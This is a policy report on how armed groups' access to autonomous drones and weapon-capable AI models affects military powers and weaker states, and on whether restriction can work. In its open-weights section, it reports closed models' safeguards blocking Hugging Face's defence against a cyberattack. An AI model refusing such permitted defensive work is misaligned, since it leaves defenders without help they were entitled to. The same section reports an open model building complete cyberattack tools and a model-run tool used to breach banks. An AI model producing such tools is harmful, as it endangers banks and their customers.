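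Running out of missiles is a more serious problem than their cost. The US Navy fired more air-defence missiles in 15 months than in the previous 30 years, according to Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles*, and TWZ reports that military leaders worried about using up missiles they would need in a war with China. A militia can therefore weaken a power against its main rival without winning an engagement. A destroyer has only the missiles loaded in port, so autonomy would add to the strain mainly by letting a group launch more drones at once. But the group would need a large supply of drones, which so far has required a state sponsor.

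### Freedom to intervene abroad

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist, developed the best-known theory of why the spread of a weapon might hurt strong states more than weak ones. Scholars had long argued over whether more nuclear-armed states would make the world safer or more dangerous. In *Beyond Optimism and Pessimism*, Kroenig (2009) asked which states would be worse off. He argued that a state loses more if it can project conventional military power over the country that gets the bomb. It could once invade that country or credibly threaten to, but now it would risk nuclear retaliation. A state that could never have invaded loses very little and may even gain, because the bomb also restrains stronger states.

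By this theory, the United States has the most to lose because it can project power almost anywhere. In the conclusion of *Beyond Optimism and Pessimism*, Kroenig says that other governments are reluctant to help stop distant proliferation because they understand their own interests perfectly well. The theory also implies that a power should worry when its allies get nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Proliferation Will Haunt 'America First'*, a more recent essay from the MIT Security Studies Program, likewise warns that nuclear-armed allies would complicate America's use of its own power.

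Kroenig developed the theory in a 2010 book, *Exporting the Bomb*. George Michael's review of the book lists how a power is harmed when another country gets nuclear weapons. The bomb deters the power from intervening, weakens its threats of force, and can draw it into regional disputes. Its allies start to doubt its guarantees, its attention is spread thinner, and other countries may want bombs of their own.

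AI weapons would give an armed group only some of the deterrence that nuclear weapons give a state. A nuclear-armed state can deter an invasion without firing anything, because a single bomb could destroy a city. A militia with autonomous drones can threaten to kill soldiers and damage ships, which makes intervention more dangerous but rarely rules it out. A group that could make a biological weapon might come closer to nuclear deterrence, although it would have to convince its enemy that it had the weapon and could control its effects.

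Armed groups are also probably harder to deter than states, which have cities and an army to lose. The Cato Institute, while defending deterrence against hostile states, conceded that it probably fails against groups like al-Qaeda, because they can move and offer no obvious target for retaliation. With nuclear weapons, a power can at least threaten the supplier. Litwak notes in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* that if terrorists got a bomb, a state would be involved as the source of either the weapon or its material. But a group can build a drone from commercial parts, so there may be no government to threaten. A militia would also use its drones routinely, whereas a nuclear state has very good reasons never to use its weapons. The power would therefore suffer repeated small losses, while Kroenig expected nuclear proliferation mainly to limit its options.

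Of the effects that the spread of nuclear weapons has on military powers, distraction applies best to AI weapons, as the Navy's worry about its missile stocks suggests. The effect on alliances may even reverse, because an ally that gets the bomb needs its protector less, while one under attack by a militia needs it more. Defending that ally costs the protector money and missiles but also gains it influence.

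The Houthis have shown how expensive a well-supplied group can be to fight. Fortune (2025) reported that they shot down seven American Reaper drones, together worth more than $200 million, in less than six weeks. The US bombing campaign ended in a truce that May. The Houthis stopped attacking American ships but kept control of northern Yemen. They did this without AI weapons, so a militia can be expensive to fight even if it has no autonomous weapons.

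The 2026 war with Iran suggests that drones won't always deter a military power. Iran had far more of them than any militia, and the United States attacked it anyway. *Disruption, Change, and Opportunity in the Central Region* (Cooper, 2026), a statement to the Senate by the admiral in charge of US forces in the Middle East, says that American and partner forces intercepted more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles. Thirteen US service members died. A militia's smaller arsenal is therefore unlikely to keep the United States out when the stakes are high. But a government that sees little at stake in a country may decide that a presence there isn't worth losses like those in January 2024, when a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. So AI weapons would mostly prevent the interventions that a power values least.

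### Attacks on a power's own territory

On 14 September 2019, 25 drones and missiles struck the oil-processing plants at Abqaiq and Khurais in Saudi Arabia, evading the advanced air defences around them. The attack halved Saudi oil production, according to The National. Al-Qaeda had tried to destroy Abqaiq in 2006 with gunmen and car bombs, but RUSI reports that guards killed the attackers before they did any damage. The comparison suggests that adopting drones and missiles gives a large advantage to anyone who wants to hit a guarded site from a distance.

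The Houthis claimed the Abqaiq attack but probably did not carry it out. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen, in its *Final report* (2020), doubted that the weapons had enough range to reach Abqaiq from Houthi territory, and did not believe that anyone in Yemen had developed or built them. A month earlier, the Houthis said they had sent ten drones against the Shaybah oilfield, more than 1,000 kilometres from their territory, but that attack did only limited damage. Abqaiq is therefore better evidence of how vulnerable infrastructure is to cheap, precise weapons than of what a militia can do alone. The panel still saw the attack as a warning about proliferation because, in its view, an attacker needs only a modest industrial base and foreign components, most of which do not count as weapons or even as dual-use goods.

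Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb is the clearest case of small drones damaging a military power at home. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front, with drones that it had smuggled into Russia and hidden in trucks. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the operation used 117 drones, each with its own operator, and took more than 18 months to prepare. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. US officials estimated that it hit about 20, of which perhaps ten were beyond repair. Even on the lower estimate, cheap drones destroyed bombers that Russia no longer builds.

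Spiderweb proved that a power's air defences can fail against small drones launched close to their targets, but not that a terrorist group could do the same. The drones were the easy part. A professional intelligence service also had to plan the operation, run people inside Russia and choose targets whose loss would hurt. An armed group whose members already live in the target country would not have to smuggle anyone across a border, and with autonomous drones it would not need 117 pilots. But it would still need secrecy, which is harder to keep as the number of drones grows. A small attack on a poorly guarded site is therefore much more plausible than a second Spiderweb.

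Weapon-capable models could do more damage at home than drones could. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings collection by American and Chinese experts, Chan gives the example of an AI-enhanced cyberattack that disrupts a country's energy or financial system. He finds biological weapons particularly worrying. Even a small chance of such an attack matters if the harm is large enough. Suppose, for illustration, that unrestricted models add one in a thousand to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people in the United States. The expected loss is then 1,000 lives a year, many times the number of American troops that drones have killed. Nobody knows the real probability, but the estimate of total harm depends far more on it than on the attacks in the Red Sea.

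### Attacks blamed on a rival

A group's attack could also provoke a power to retaliate against the wrong country. Chan describes a non-state actor that attacks one country while making the attack appear to come from another. He recommends emergency channels that the United States and China could use to identify the source before either escalates.

AI weapons would make it easier to misidentify an attacker. Investigators have usually treated sophistication as evidence that a state was responsible, since few other groups could manage a complex cyberattack or a precise long-range strike. Once a capable model lets a small group do such things, sophistication is much weaker evidence of a state's involvement. States could then blame their own attacks on criminals, which would make honest denials harder to believe.

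The attack on Abqaiq shows how long attribution can take. Reuters' *U.N. investigators find Yemen's Houthis did not carry out Saudi oil attack* (2020) reports that the United States, European powers and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied involvement. The UN panel delivered its report in late December, more than three months after the attack, and cleared the Houthis without establishing who had fired the weapons. In 2020 the UN Secretariat concluded that the cruise missiles and drones were of Iranian origin. According to Crisis Group, Iran's foreign minister said that Washington had coerced the Secretariat into relying on forged documents. A government facing a crisis would have to decide how to respond long before such an inquiry finished.

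But Abqaiq only weakly supports the fear itself. The misleading evidence was an armed group's claim of responsibility, which the governments concerned did not believe. They thought a state had attacked, yet no war followed. Investigators also had debris to examine, as they would after most drone attacks. The argument is stronger for cyberattacks. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, names cyber and information operations as the areas where attribution is especially difficult. The argument is also stronger when two powers are already close to war and each expects the other to strike.

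No armed group has yet clearly started a crisis between great powers with an AI weapon. The risk is still hard to dismiss, because a war between nuclear powers would harm each of them more than any militia could. A group would need only one convincing attack to start such a crisis, so controls that only stop groups from building large arsenals, which is what Russell hopes for, would do little to prevent it.

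### How serious the harm would be

Sceptics can accept that all these losses are possible and still think they are too small to influence a great power's policy. Terrorists have killed many people, but they have rarely changed which countries dominate the world. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people and left the United States as powerful as before. Much of the lasting damage to its position came from the wars it chose to fight afterwards. Islamic State once had tens of thousands of fighters and controlled large parts of Iraq and Syria. Cooper now estimates that it has several hundred core members there.

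For drones, this objection is largely right. Nothing in the record suggests that a militia with autonomous drones could end a great power's dominance, and imagining that one could makes Tegmark's argument sound stronger than it is. But a government can have good reason to prevent much smaller harms. Its citizens' safety is part of its security, and an attack that does modest direct damage can still provoke a harmful overreaction. The record is also a poor guide to weapon-capable models, which might supply skills that past terrorists lacked.

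The powers can also buy the world's best defences. The Washington Examiner's *US has 'flipped the cost curve' in countering Iranian drones* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Cooper was claiming that cheaper American defences had forced Iran to switch to more expensive drones. If a state that mass-produces drones cannot overcome these defences, a militia has little chance. Lasers may lower the cost of defence further, and Mitchell writes that they could fire for a few dollars a shot.

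Iran, however, fired from a country that the United States and its partners were watching closely, at bases and cities they had prepared to defend. A group inside a power's borders can choose among thousands of power stations, airports and public events, and the government cannot put a crew with interceptors at each one. Good defences push attackers towards less protected targets. They reduce the harm from the spread of drones but don't eliminate it, and they do nothing against an epidemic. A power that relies on defence also pays for it every year, whether or not anyone attacks, and that spending is part of what the spread of these weapons costs.

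The most ambitious objection is that AI will strengthen states more than their challengers. A government can combine AI with satellites, surveillance, factories and trained forces, and states would have almost all of the advantage that CSIS sees in coordinating thousands of drones. Military powers can also copy cheap weapons. Cooper says that in the war with Iran, US forces used long-range one-way attack drones in combat for the first time, at about a tenth of the usual cost for comparable missions. A militia may gain a few AI-enabled drones while its enemy becomes much better at locating its members.

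This may well turn out to be true, and if so, Tegmark is wrong that the dominant countries will be the biggest losers. But it would not refute the second premise, which compares a world where armed groups have AI weapons with one where they don't. A power can benefit greatly from its own AI in both. An army that has become twice as effective is still better off if the militia it faces cannot protect its drones from jamming, and a country with excellent surveillance is still safer if no cult has an expert tutor in biology. The objection would succeed only if a power could not have these weapons without letting armed groups have them too.

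### Whether weaker states would lose more

Kroenig measured a power's loss by the territory over which it could no longer use force freely. When insurgents acquire the weapons, that territory is usually the government's own country. Mali cannot intervene on another continent, but it needs to move troops to its northern towns, and armed groups' drones already make that harder. Unlike a great power fighting insurgents there, the Malian government cannot withdraw.

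Weaker states are also less able to absorb an attack. Michael cites the strategist Fred Iklé, who warned that many developing countries could collapse after a nuclear strike on one or two of their main cities. Qi makes a similar point about AI, noting that in some countries even a small group could cause disproportionate disruption. Wealth offers only partial protection, as Saudi Arabia's experience shows. In May 2026 Cooper told the Senate that the war had broken the supply chain from Tehran to its proxies. Two months later the Houthis declared a ban on Saudi-linked shipping and claimed strikes on two tankers, according to AFP's *Yemen's Houthis claim strikes on 2 Saudi oil tankers in Red Sea*. Xinhua's *Yemen's Houthis claim downed Saudi drone; Red Sea tanker reports close splash* (2026) reported that they also claimed to have hit Saudi energy facilities with missiles and drones.

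Weaker states would probably lose more security relative to their size than the military powers would, and face a greater risk of their governments falling. The military powers would lose more influence abroad because they have more of it, and the United States would lose more than China, which intervenes far from home less often. This difference could shrink as China's interests abroad grow. Michael notes that China once favoured spreading nuclear weapons to poorer countries but turned against it as its power increased.

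Some of the weaker states' losses also hurt military powers. About 10 per cent of the world's seaborne trade passed through the Red Sea in 2023, according to CSIS, and the damage at Abqaiq reduced the world's energy supply as well as Saudi Arabia's income. But the United States can limit this harm to itself by escorting fewer ships or buying oil elsewhere, while Saudi Arabia has to defend its ports, however expensive that is.

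## When a power gains from letting weapons spread

Iran chose to arm the Houthis, which is partly why Saudi Arabia has to defend its ports. Governments also sell drones to customers who might lose them, and let their companies publish AI models that anyone can download. In each case, the government expects a gain that it would give up by restricting the spread of these weapons. These forgone gains probably make up most of C, the cost of restriction, in the inequality d × H > C.

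### Arming a proxy

A state that arms a militia can hurt a rival without fighting it. The state pays for weapons and training, while the militia supplies the fighters and suffers most of the retaliation. As long as nobody can prove the state's role, the rival also finds it harder to justify striking the state.

The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen, which monitors the arms embargo on the Houthis, has gradually gathered evidence of what Iran gives them. In an early finding quoted by Crisis Group, the panel held Iran in breach of the embargo because it "failed to take the necessary measures to prevent" missiles and drones from reaching the Houthis and their allies. That wording left open who had sent the weapons. Seven years into the war, according to TRENDS MENA's *Houthi rebels continue violating Yemen arms embargo*, the panel still had not confirmed that Iran was directly involved, and Tehran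 admitted only to political support. The panel has since reported that the Houthis receive weapons, money, training and technical help from Iran, Iraqi armed groups and Hezbollah. According to the news site South24, the panel documented in 2025 that Iranian missile and drone experts were still working in Yemen.

Iran never hid its role very well. In June 2025 Yemen's government seized 750 tons of weapons and other illicit goods, including missiles that resembled Iranian ones, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Panel of Experts Confirm Growing Houthi Threats in Yemen and Across Region*. But a denial that hardly anyone believes can still be useful, because a government that wants to avoid war can cite the lack of proof as a reason not to retaliate.

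In return, Iran got a force that could attack its enemies from the south. According to Yemen Monitor, the panel counted more than 220 Houthi missile and drone attacks on Israel and two merchant ships sunk in July 2025. In September 2026 the Houthis took control of the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, according to Reuters' *How Yemen's Houthis went from a small mountain militia* (2026). The Houthis had already worn down the US Navy's missile stocks, and Iran did not have to risk its own ships.

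Al-Qadhi (2026) argues in *How the Houthis’ Enemies Made Them a Regional Power* that Iranian backing only partly explains the Houthis' rise, and that two decades of miscalculation by their rivals in Yemen, the Gulf and the West also helped. If he is right, Iran got more in return for its support because the movement was gaining strength anyway, but withholding that support would also have prevented less of the harm.

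With autonomous weapons, a militia would need fewer foreign trainers, so its sponsor would leave fewer traces. But a militia that needs less help is also harder to control. The Houthis are making and assembling more weapons locally from commercial components, according to the UN findings in Khabar Agency's *تقرير فريق الخبراء الأممي* (2026). This is already making them less dependent on Iran, which will have less support to withhold if it one day wants them to stop firing.

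Tegmark's claim is about dominant military powers, and Iran is at best a marginal military power. Kroenig's point about lost freedom to use force suggests why Iran and a dominant power might view the spread of weapons differently. Iran was never going to invade Yemen, so a well-armed Yemeni militia limits its freedom of action very little, but it limits the United States and Saudi Arabia considerably. By this reasoning, a state's interest in restricting weapons should grow with its conventional strength.

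### The abolition of privateering

The best historical test of that idea is the abolition of privateering. For centuries governments licensed private shipowners, known as privateers, to capture enemy merchant ships for profit. This let a country with few warships threaten a great naval power's trade at little public expense. Britain and France declared that they would not license privateers during the Crimean War, according to an introductory note on the legal site Lagen.nu. When the war ended in 1856, they and the other leading European powers made the ban permanent in the Declaration of Paris, whose first article reads "Privateering is, and remains, abolished", according to the ICRC's treaty database.

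The United States refused to join the Declaration of Paris. Its government claimed that a nation without a strong navy needed privateers, according to the encyclopedia entry *Paris, Declaration of*. Without them, the country would have had to pay to build a great navy, according to a contemporary article in the Marx and Engels Collected Works. *The Declaration of Paris Negotiation* reports that William Marcy, the secretary of state, offered to sign if the powers added a fifth article protecting all private property at sea except contraband. His article would also have stopped navies from seizing enemy merchant ships, so the strong naval powers would have given up something comparable. Not all the powers accepted it.

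Britain had the United States in mind. *‘Catching Brother Jonathan in the Trap which He Laid for Us’*, a chapter in *Power, Law and the End of Privateering*, describes how the prospect of war with the Americans in 1856 helped persuade the British government to consider the bargain. The next chapter, *‘That Moral League of Nations Against the United States’*, argues that the declaration was meant to isolate the Americans and then force them to accept the abolition of privateering.

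The American position reversed in 1861, when the Civil War began and the Confederacy licensed privateers to attack Northern shipping. The US government offered to join the declaration, but the talks failed. The Union now faced an opponent with almost no navy, and its interest in a ban had grown with its relative strength, as the theory predicts.

The rest of the history fits less neatly. Virtually every other state joined the declaration, including many with weak navies. The declaration also protected neutral trade, which gave them another reason to join. In exchange for the ban, Britain gave up its right to seize enemy goods on neutral ships, and some British politicians resented the concession. In 1875 Robert Schenck, the American minister in London, reported that the House of Commons had disposed of a Conservative member's motion on the subject by 261 votes to 36. He warned in *General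 Schenck to Mr. Fish* that the vote did not reflect the real division of opinion in Parliament. The naval historian Crawford notes that the United States also stayed out of a 1907 convention that reaffirmed abolition, although by then it had one of the world's largest navies.

Conventional strength gives a state a reason to want AI weapons restricted, but other interests can outweigh it. Strong states also arm proxies when fighting a rival directly is too dangerous, as the United States did when it gave Stinger anti-aircraft missiles to Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet army. A nuclear power cannot safely use its conventional strength against another nuclear power. So although the United States and China need militias less than Iran does in most conflicts, either could still be tempted to arm a militia that was fighting the other.

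### Selling drones

Started in 1987, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement among 35 states to limit the spread of missiles and unmanned aircraft that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its strictest rules cover Category I, which includes any complete system able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Ford (2020) explains in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that these thresholds define what the regime treats as a nuclear-capable missile. Members are supposed to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to Category I exports, which in practice means refusing nearly all of them. They have more discretion over the less capable systems in Category II.

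Large military drones such as the American Reaper fell into Category I of the Missile Technology Control Regime, even though buyers wanted them for surveillance and air strikes. Friendly governments such as the United Arab Emirates struggled to get them, while China, which is not a member of the regime, and Turkey were selling their own drones. From 2017 the United States proposed relaxing the guidelines, and supporters argued that foreign competition was eroding American manufacturers' advantage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Others wanted to preserve standards that many considered effective.

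In July 2020 the first Trump administration announced that it would unilaterally treat Category I drones that cannot fly faster than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, which removed the presumption of denial. The White House said the old standards hurt American industry and weakened deterrence by constraining allies, the news agency BSS reported. Weapons manufacturers had lobbied for such a change for years, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. In January 2025 the Biden administration loosened the controls further for certain partners with strong export controls of their own, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Loosens Missile Technology Export Controls* (2025).

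The second Trump administration went further in September 2025, when it decided to treat large drones like fighter jets for export. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* says the change cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* quotes an American official who expected the United States to become "the premier drone provider" under the new policy and stop leaving the market to Turkish and Chinese sellers.

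The official is in effect arguing that d is close to zero. If Saudi Arabia can buy a Chinese drone instead, an American refusal prevents very little, and the United States loses both the sale and the influence it would have had while the buyer depended on it for years of training and spare parts. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that the targeted spread of American missiles and drones is part of the solution to today's security problems. The Washington Institute's *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* also welcomes the 2025 change, but calls for updated nonproliferation standards and robust safeguards to go with it.

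The American decisions probably did little to help armed groups directly. A militia could hardly operate a captured Reaper, and the MTCR never restricted the small drones that armed groups use, because they are far below its thresholds. Some of the exports may reduce the harm from militias, since Saudi Arabia could use its Reapers against the Houthis.

The episode is more worrying as a precedent. The United States loosened a rule meant to slow the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and one of its main reasons was commercial competition. Small autonomous munitions are cheaper to develop than Reapers and will have more sellers, so exporters will be even more tempted to argue that someone else will supply them. But that argument is about sales to governments. A power could refuse governments that are likely to lose the weapons or pass them on, and it would lose much less business than if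 it stopped selling altogether.

### Publishing AI models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. When a government lets a company publish one, militias and criminals can get it along with everyone else, even though the government did not set out to arm them. Neither the company nor the government can recall the model afterwards. If the model is capable enough to count as a weapon, publishing it spreads that weapon more widely than any arms dealer could.

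Most Chinese AI developers publish their models' weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain why this suits the Chinese government. China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. Publishing the weights lets developers around the world improve the models without using Chinese chips. It also lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to the models, which reduces China's dependence on the American company Nvidia.

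Security gives Beijing another reason to support open weights, a policy that spreads a potential weapon. A ministry or army that has a model's weights can run it offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut off its access.

Foreign influence is the benefit China would find hardest to get any other way. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises to help developing countries obtain AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, expects countries that adopt the models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Wide use also improves the models. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a cycle in which adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000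 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

A government that withheld its models would also lose goodwill. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Pakistan, a founding member of the new organisation, warned at a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". At the same meeting, Clément Delangue, who heads the model-sharing company Hugging Face, gave an example of an open model helping defenders. He said that when his company tried to use closed American models against a cyberattack, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open Chinese model.

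The United States wants the same influence. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government said that open models have "geostrategic value" and promised to create "a supportive environment" for them (MacCarthy and Schonander, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

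American politicians have also noticed the danger. On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They found that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. Much of their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) is about dependence. They compare the models to the cheap Chinese drones that American police forces and power companies came to rely on before Washington restricted new ones in December 2025.

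Recent reports also describe a more direct threat. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. It performed about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Within weeks, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model.

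The chairmen complain that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete on price and performance, and their first group of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative". So even politicians who are alarmed by what anyone can do with a downloaded model want their own country to publish better ones. An American open model as capable as Zhipu's would be just as available to criminals, although American developers might release their models more carefully. The chairmen's position makes more sense as a response to Chinese influence than as a nonproliferation policy.

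Open weights are probably the largest benefit that powers would have to give up. A power that refuses to arm militias loses some leverage in particular conflicts, and one that refuses risky customers loses part of a market. A ban on open weights would affect a country's whole AI industry and its standing in the developing world. Under a narrower rule for only the most dangerous models, powers would give up much less. Huang Li, a Chinese researcher whom Cheung and Wang cite, proposes barring companies from publishing models that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

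### Divided interests and later harm

So far this report has treated a state's interest as the interest of the whole country, but the people who decide whether to spread a weapon rarely bear all the harm that results. A drone manufacturer keeps the profit from a sale, while taxpayers and soldiers bear most of the harm if the drone ends up with the wrong people. The Quds Force, the branch of Iran's military that trains the Houthis, presumably owes some of its budget and influence to having proxies to train, so its officers would lose from a policy of restraint even if Iran as a whole gained.

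Companies don't always favour releasing their models openly. Zhipu's product director told an interviewer that open models bring fame and some business, and that Americans would not trust a Chinese company's closed service. But ByteDance keeps its main models closed, and Alibaba's managers have reportedly resisted engineers who wanted to publish everything, because it earns money from paid access. Such companies would find restrictions on open weights easy to accept, and might even profit from them.

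Parts of one government can also pursue conflicting aims. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would develop best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". His own administration's action plan encourages companies to publish such models. In September Bessent proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that threaten national security, while Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is".

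Current leaders also have less to lose from harm that comes late. Suppose that arming a group brings a gain B now and a loss L to the country in ten years, and that the leader expects to bear only a share s of that loss. The country benefits if B > L, but the leader benefits if

B > s × L.

In an invented example, arming a group brings a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, and the leader counts the whole gain but only one fifth of the loss, which is 6. The leader arms the group because 10 is more than 6, although the country ends up 20 worse off. The leader may do this even after forecasting the loss accurately.

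Supporters of restriction can reply that sponsors also misjudge the consequences. The gains from spreading a weapon are immediate and easy to see, while the harm comes later and in ways nobody expected. If sponsors systematically underestimate that harm, their behaviour is poor evidence of their interests, and restriction is worth more to them than they think.

Privateering is good evidence for this reply. In 1856 the US government saw privateers as a weapon it could use against a European navy, but within five years it was trying to outlaw an enemy's privateers.

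The Houthis are much weaker evidence. They have used their weapons mainly against Iran's adversaries, and most of the wider harm has fallen on countries other than Iran. The UN panel found that the Houthis and al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen had agreed to transfer weapons and coordinate attacks on the Yemeni government, and that the Houthis were smuggling small arms with al-Shabaab, an armed group in Somalia. Iran has faced diplomatic consequences. In November 2026 the Security Council unanimously moved to cut off the components that the Houthis use to build drones and missiles (Kossaify, 2026, *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile production*). But a sponsor that is indifferent to harm in Yemen and Somalia may have judged its own interests correctly, in which case better forecasts would not change its policy.

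It is too early to judge the loosened American rules on drones, but the Chinese government seems to be reassessing open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that Beijing could have stopped recent releases and did not, so officials cannot have considered the risk unacceptable. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China. A sustained campaign may require that much computing power, but the South Korean breaches suggest that an attacker can do serious damage with far less than a state's resources.

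On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. It said it wanted to prevent their "improper proliferation", citing AI that writes malicious code to attack critical infrastructure as an example, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). Chan Ho-Him's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) reports that the draft could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion parameters or more, a size that at least two Chinese models already exceed. Beijing may also want to keep its best technology from American competitors, so the draft does not prove that it now fears armed groups or criminals. Foreigners could still use the models through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*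 (2026). That would let China keep much of the revenue and influence without its companies giving up the weights.

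## Whether export controls, security and other restrictions can work

Export rules like the ones China has drafted support the argument only if the third premise is true, that restriction can prevent non-state actors from getting AI weapons or delay them by a useful amount. Governments have been trying to keep other weapons from such groups since at least the 1970s. Their success has depended largely on how the weapon is made and who else wants its parts.

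### What makes a weapon controllable

A weapon is easier to control if it needs a scarce input, few suppliers can make it, its production is hard to hide, and its critical part has no civilian use. Nuclear weapons meet these conditions fairly well. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, few countries can produce either, the plants are large, and civilian power stations rarely use weapons-grade uranium. The table shows how well AI weapons meet the same conditions, with shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles for comparison.

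| Weapon | Scarce input | Few suppliers | Visible production | Critical part has no civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder-fired missile | Partly (guidance system) | Yes, about 20 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Home-made autonomous drone | No | No | Only in bulk | No |
| Factory-made autonomous munition | Partly | Fairly few, but growing | Yes | Partly |
| Advanced swarm | Yes (coordination software) | Yes | Partly | Partly |
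| Weapon-capable model before release | Yes (AI chips) | Yes | Yes (large data centres) | No |
| Weapon-capable model with public weights | No | No | No | No |

Home-made drones are hard to control unless someone builds thousands, because their motors, cameras and small computers are the same ones that hobbyists and farmers buy. Factory-made munitions are easier to control because a company has to assemble them, a government can license each sale, and civilians don't need them for work such as crop spraying. To control advanced swarms, a state mainly has to protect the software, which few others could write, as it protects other military secrets.

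Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, which few companies can make. But once the developer of a weapon-capable model publishes its weights, anyone can copy the file.

### Shoulder-fired missiles

Efforts to control shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, known as man-portable air defence systems or MANPADS, have come closer to success than those for any other portable weapon. Like the weapons in Tegmark's argument, these missiles let a lightly armed group destroy something very expensive. Schroeder's *Global efforts to control MANPADS* reports that manufacturers had made about a million by the mid-2000s, and that 500,000 to 750,000 remained in stocks worldwide.

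Governments supplied many of the missiles that terrorists and insurgents acquired. In the 1980s the CIA gave hundreds of Stinger missiles to Afghan rebels, while the US government refused to sell them to Jordan and Saudi Arabia for fear that terrorists would get them. The rebels reportedly used Stingers to shoot down nearly 270 Soviet planes and helicopters. But the CIA had little control over the rebel groups, and the missiles spread to terrorists and state sponsors of terrorism.

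In 1990 the United States began trying to buy the Stingers back, and accounts of the result conflict. Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* reports that it offered $100,000 or more per missile and recovered only a few dozen. BICC's *FIM-92 Stinger*, an entry in a German research centre's weapons guide, describes a $55 million programme to buy back around 300 and reports that the United States recovered most of the missiles it had delivered. Schroeder reports that as many as 600 were still missing in 1996. The official accounts are classified, and estimates of how many Stingers the rebels received run from about 500 to 2,000, so nobody outside the US government can determine which account is right. In all three, some missiles were never recovered. The rebels had good reason to keep them because they were still fighting the Afghan air force.

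A buy-back in Somalia went better. Eritrea had given the warlord Hussein Aideed about 43 missiles in 1998, and in 2003 American agents bought 41 of them for $500,000. Aideed no longer needed them. But he may already have sold some. In November 2002 attackers fired two missiles at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa, Kenya, and narrowly missed. UN investigators thought those missiles might have been Aideed's.

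Export rules are meant to stop such transfers before anyone has to buy the weapons back. In December 2000 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate controls on conventional arms exports, agreed to supply shoulder-fired missiles only to governments or their authorised agents. Buyers had to count their missiles, store them apart from the launchers, report losses and ask permission before reselling. After the Mombasa attack, the members also banned private brokers and required round-the-clock surveillance of storage sites. About 95 countries adopted these standards through Wassenaar and regional organisations. But none of these organisations can enforce the rules, and Iran, North Korea and Pakistan, which make such missiles, belong to none of them.

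The United States backed the rules with inspections and money. In 2003 the Pentagon raised the share of exported Stingers that its officials must inspect each year from 5 per cent to 100 per cent. By 2007 American programmes had destroyed, or secured commitments to destroy, about 29,000 missiles in 18 countries. The State Department spent less than $50 million over five years on this work, which also covered hundreds of thousands of other small arms. Defending aircraft would have cost far more. The Department of Homeland Security estimated that an anti-missile laser would cost about $1 million per airliner even after a thousand installations, or at least $1 billion for a thousand airliners. The Arms Control Association's *MANPADS at a Glance* gives a later State Department total of nearly 41,000 weapons destroyed, including anti-tank missiles.

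These gains can disappear when a government falls. Looters carried off many of Iraq's estimated 5,000 missiles in 2003, and US analysts tripled their estimate of the world's black-market stock to 6,000. *MANPADS on the Loose* (Roach and Zuckerman, 2012) reports that about 10,000 missiles were unaccounted for after Muammar Qadhafi's government fell in Libya in 2011.

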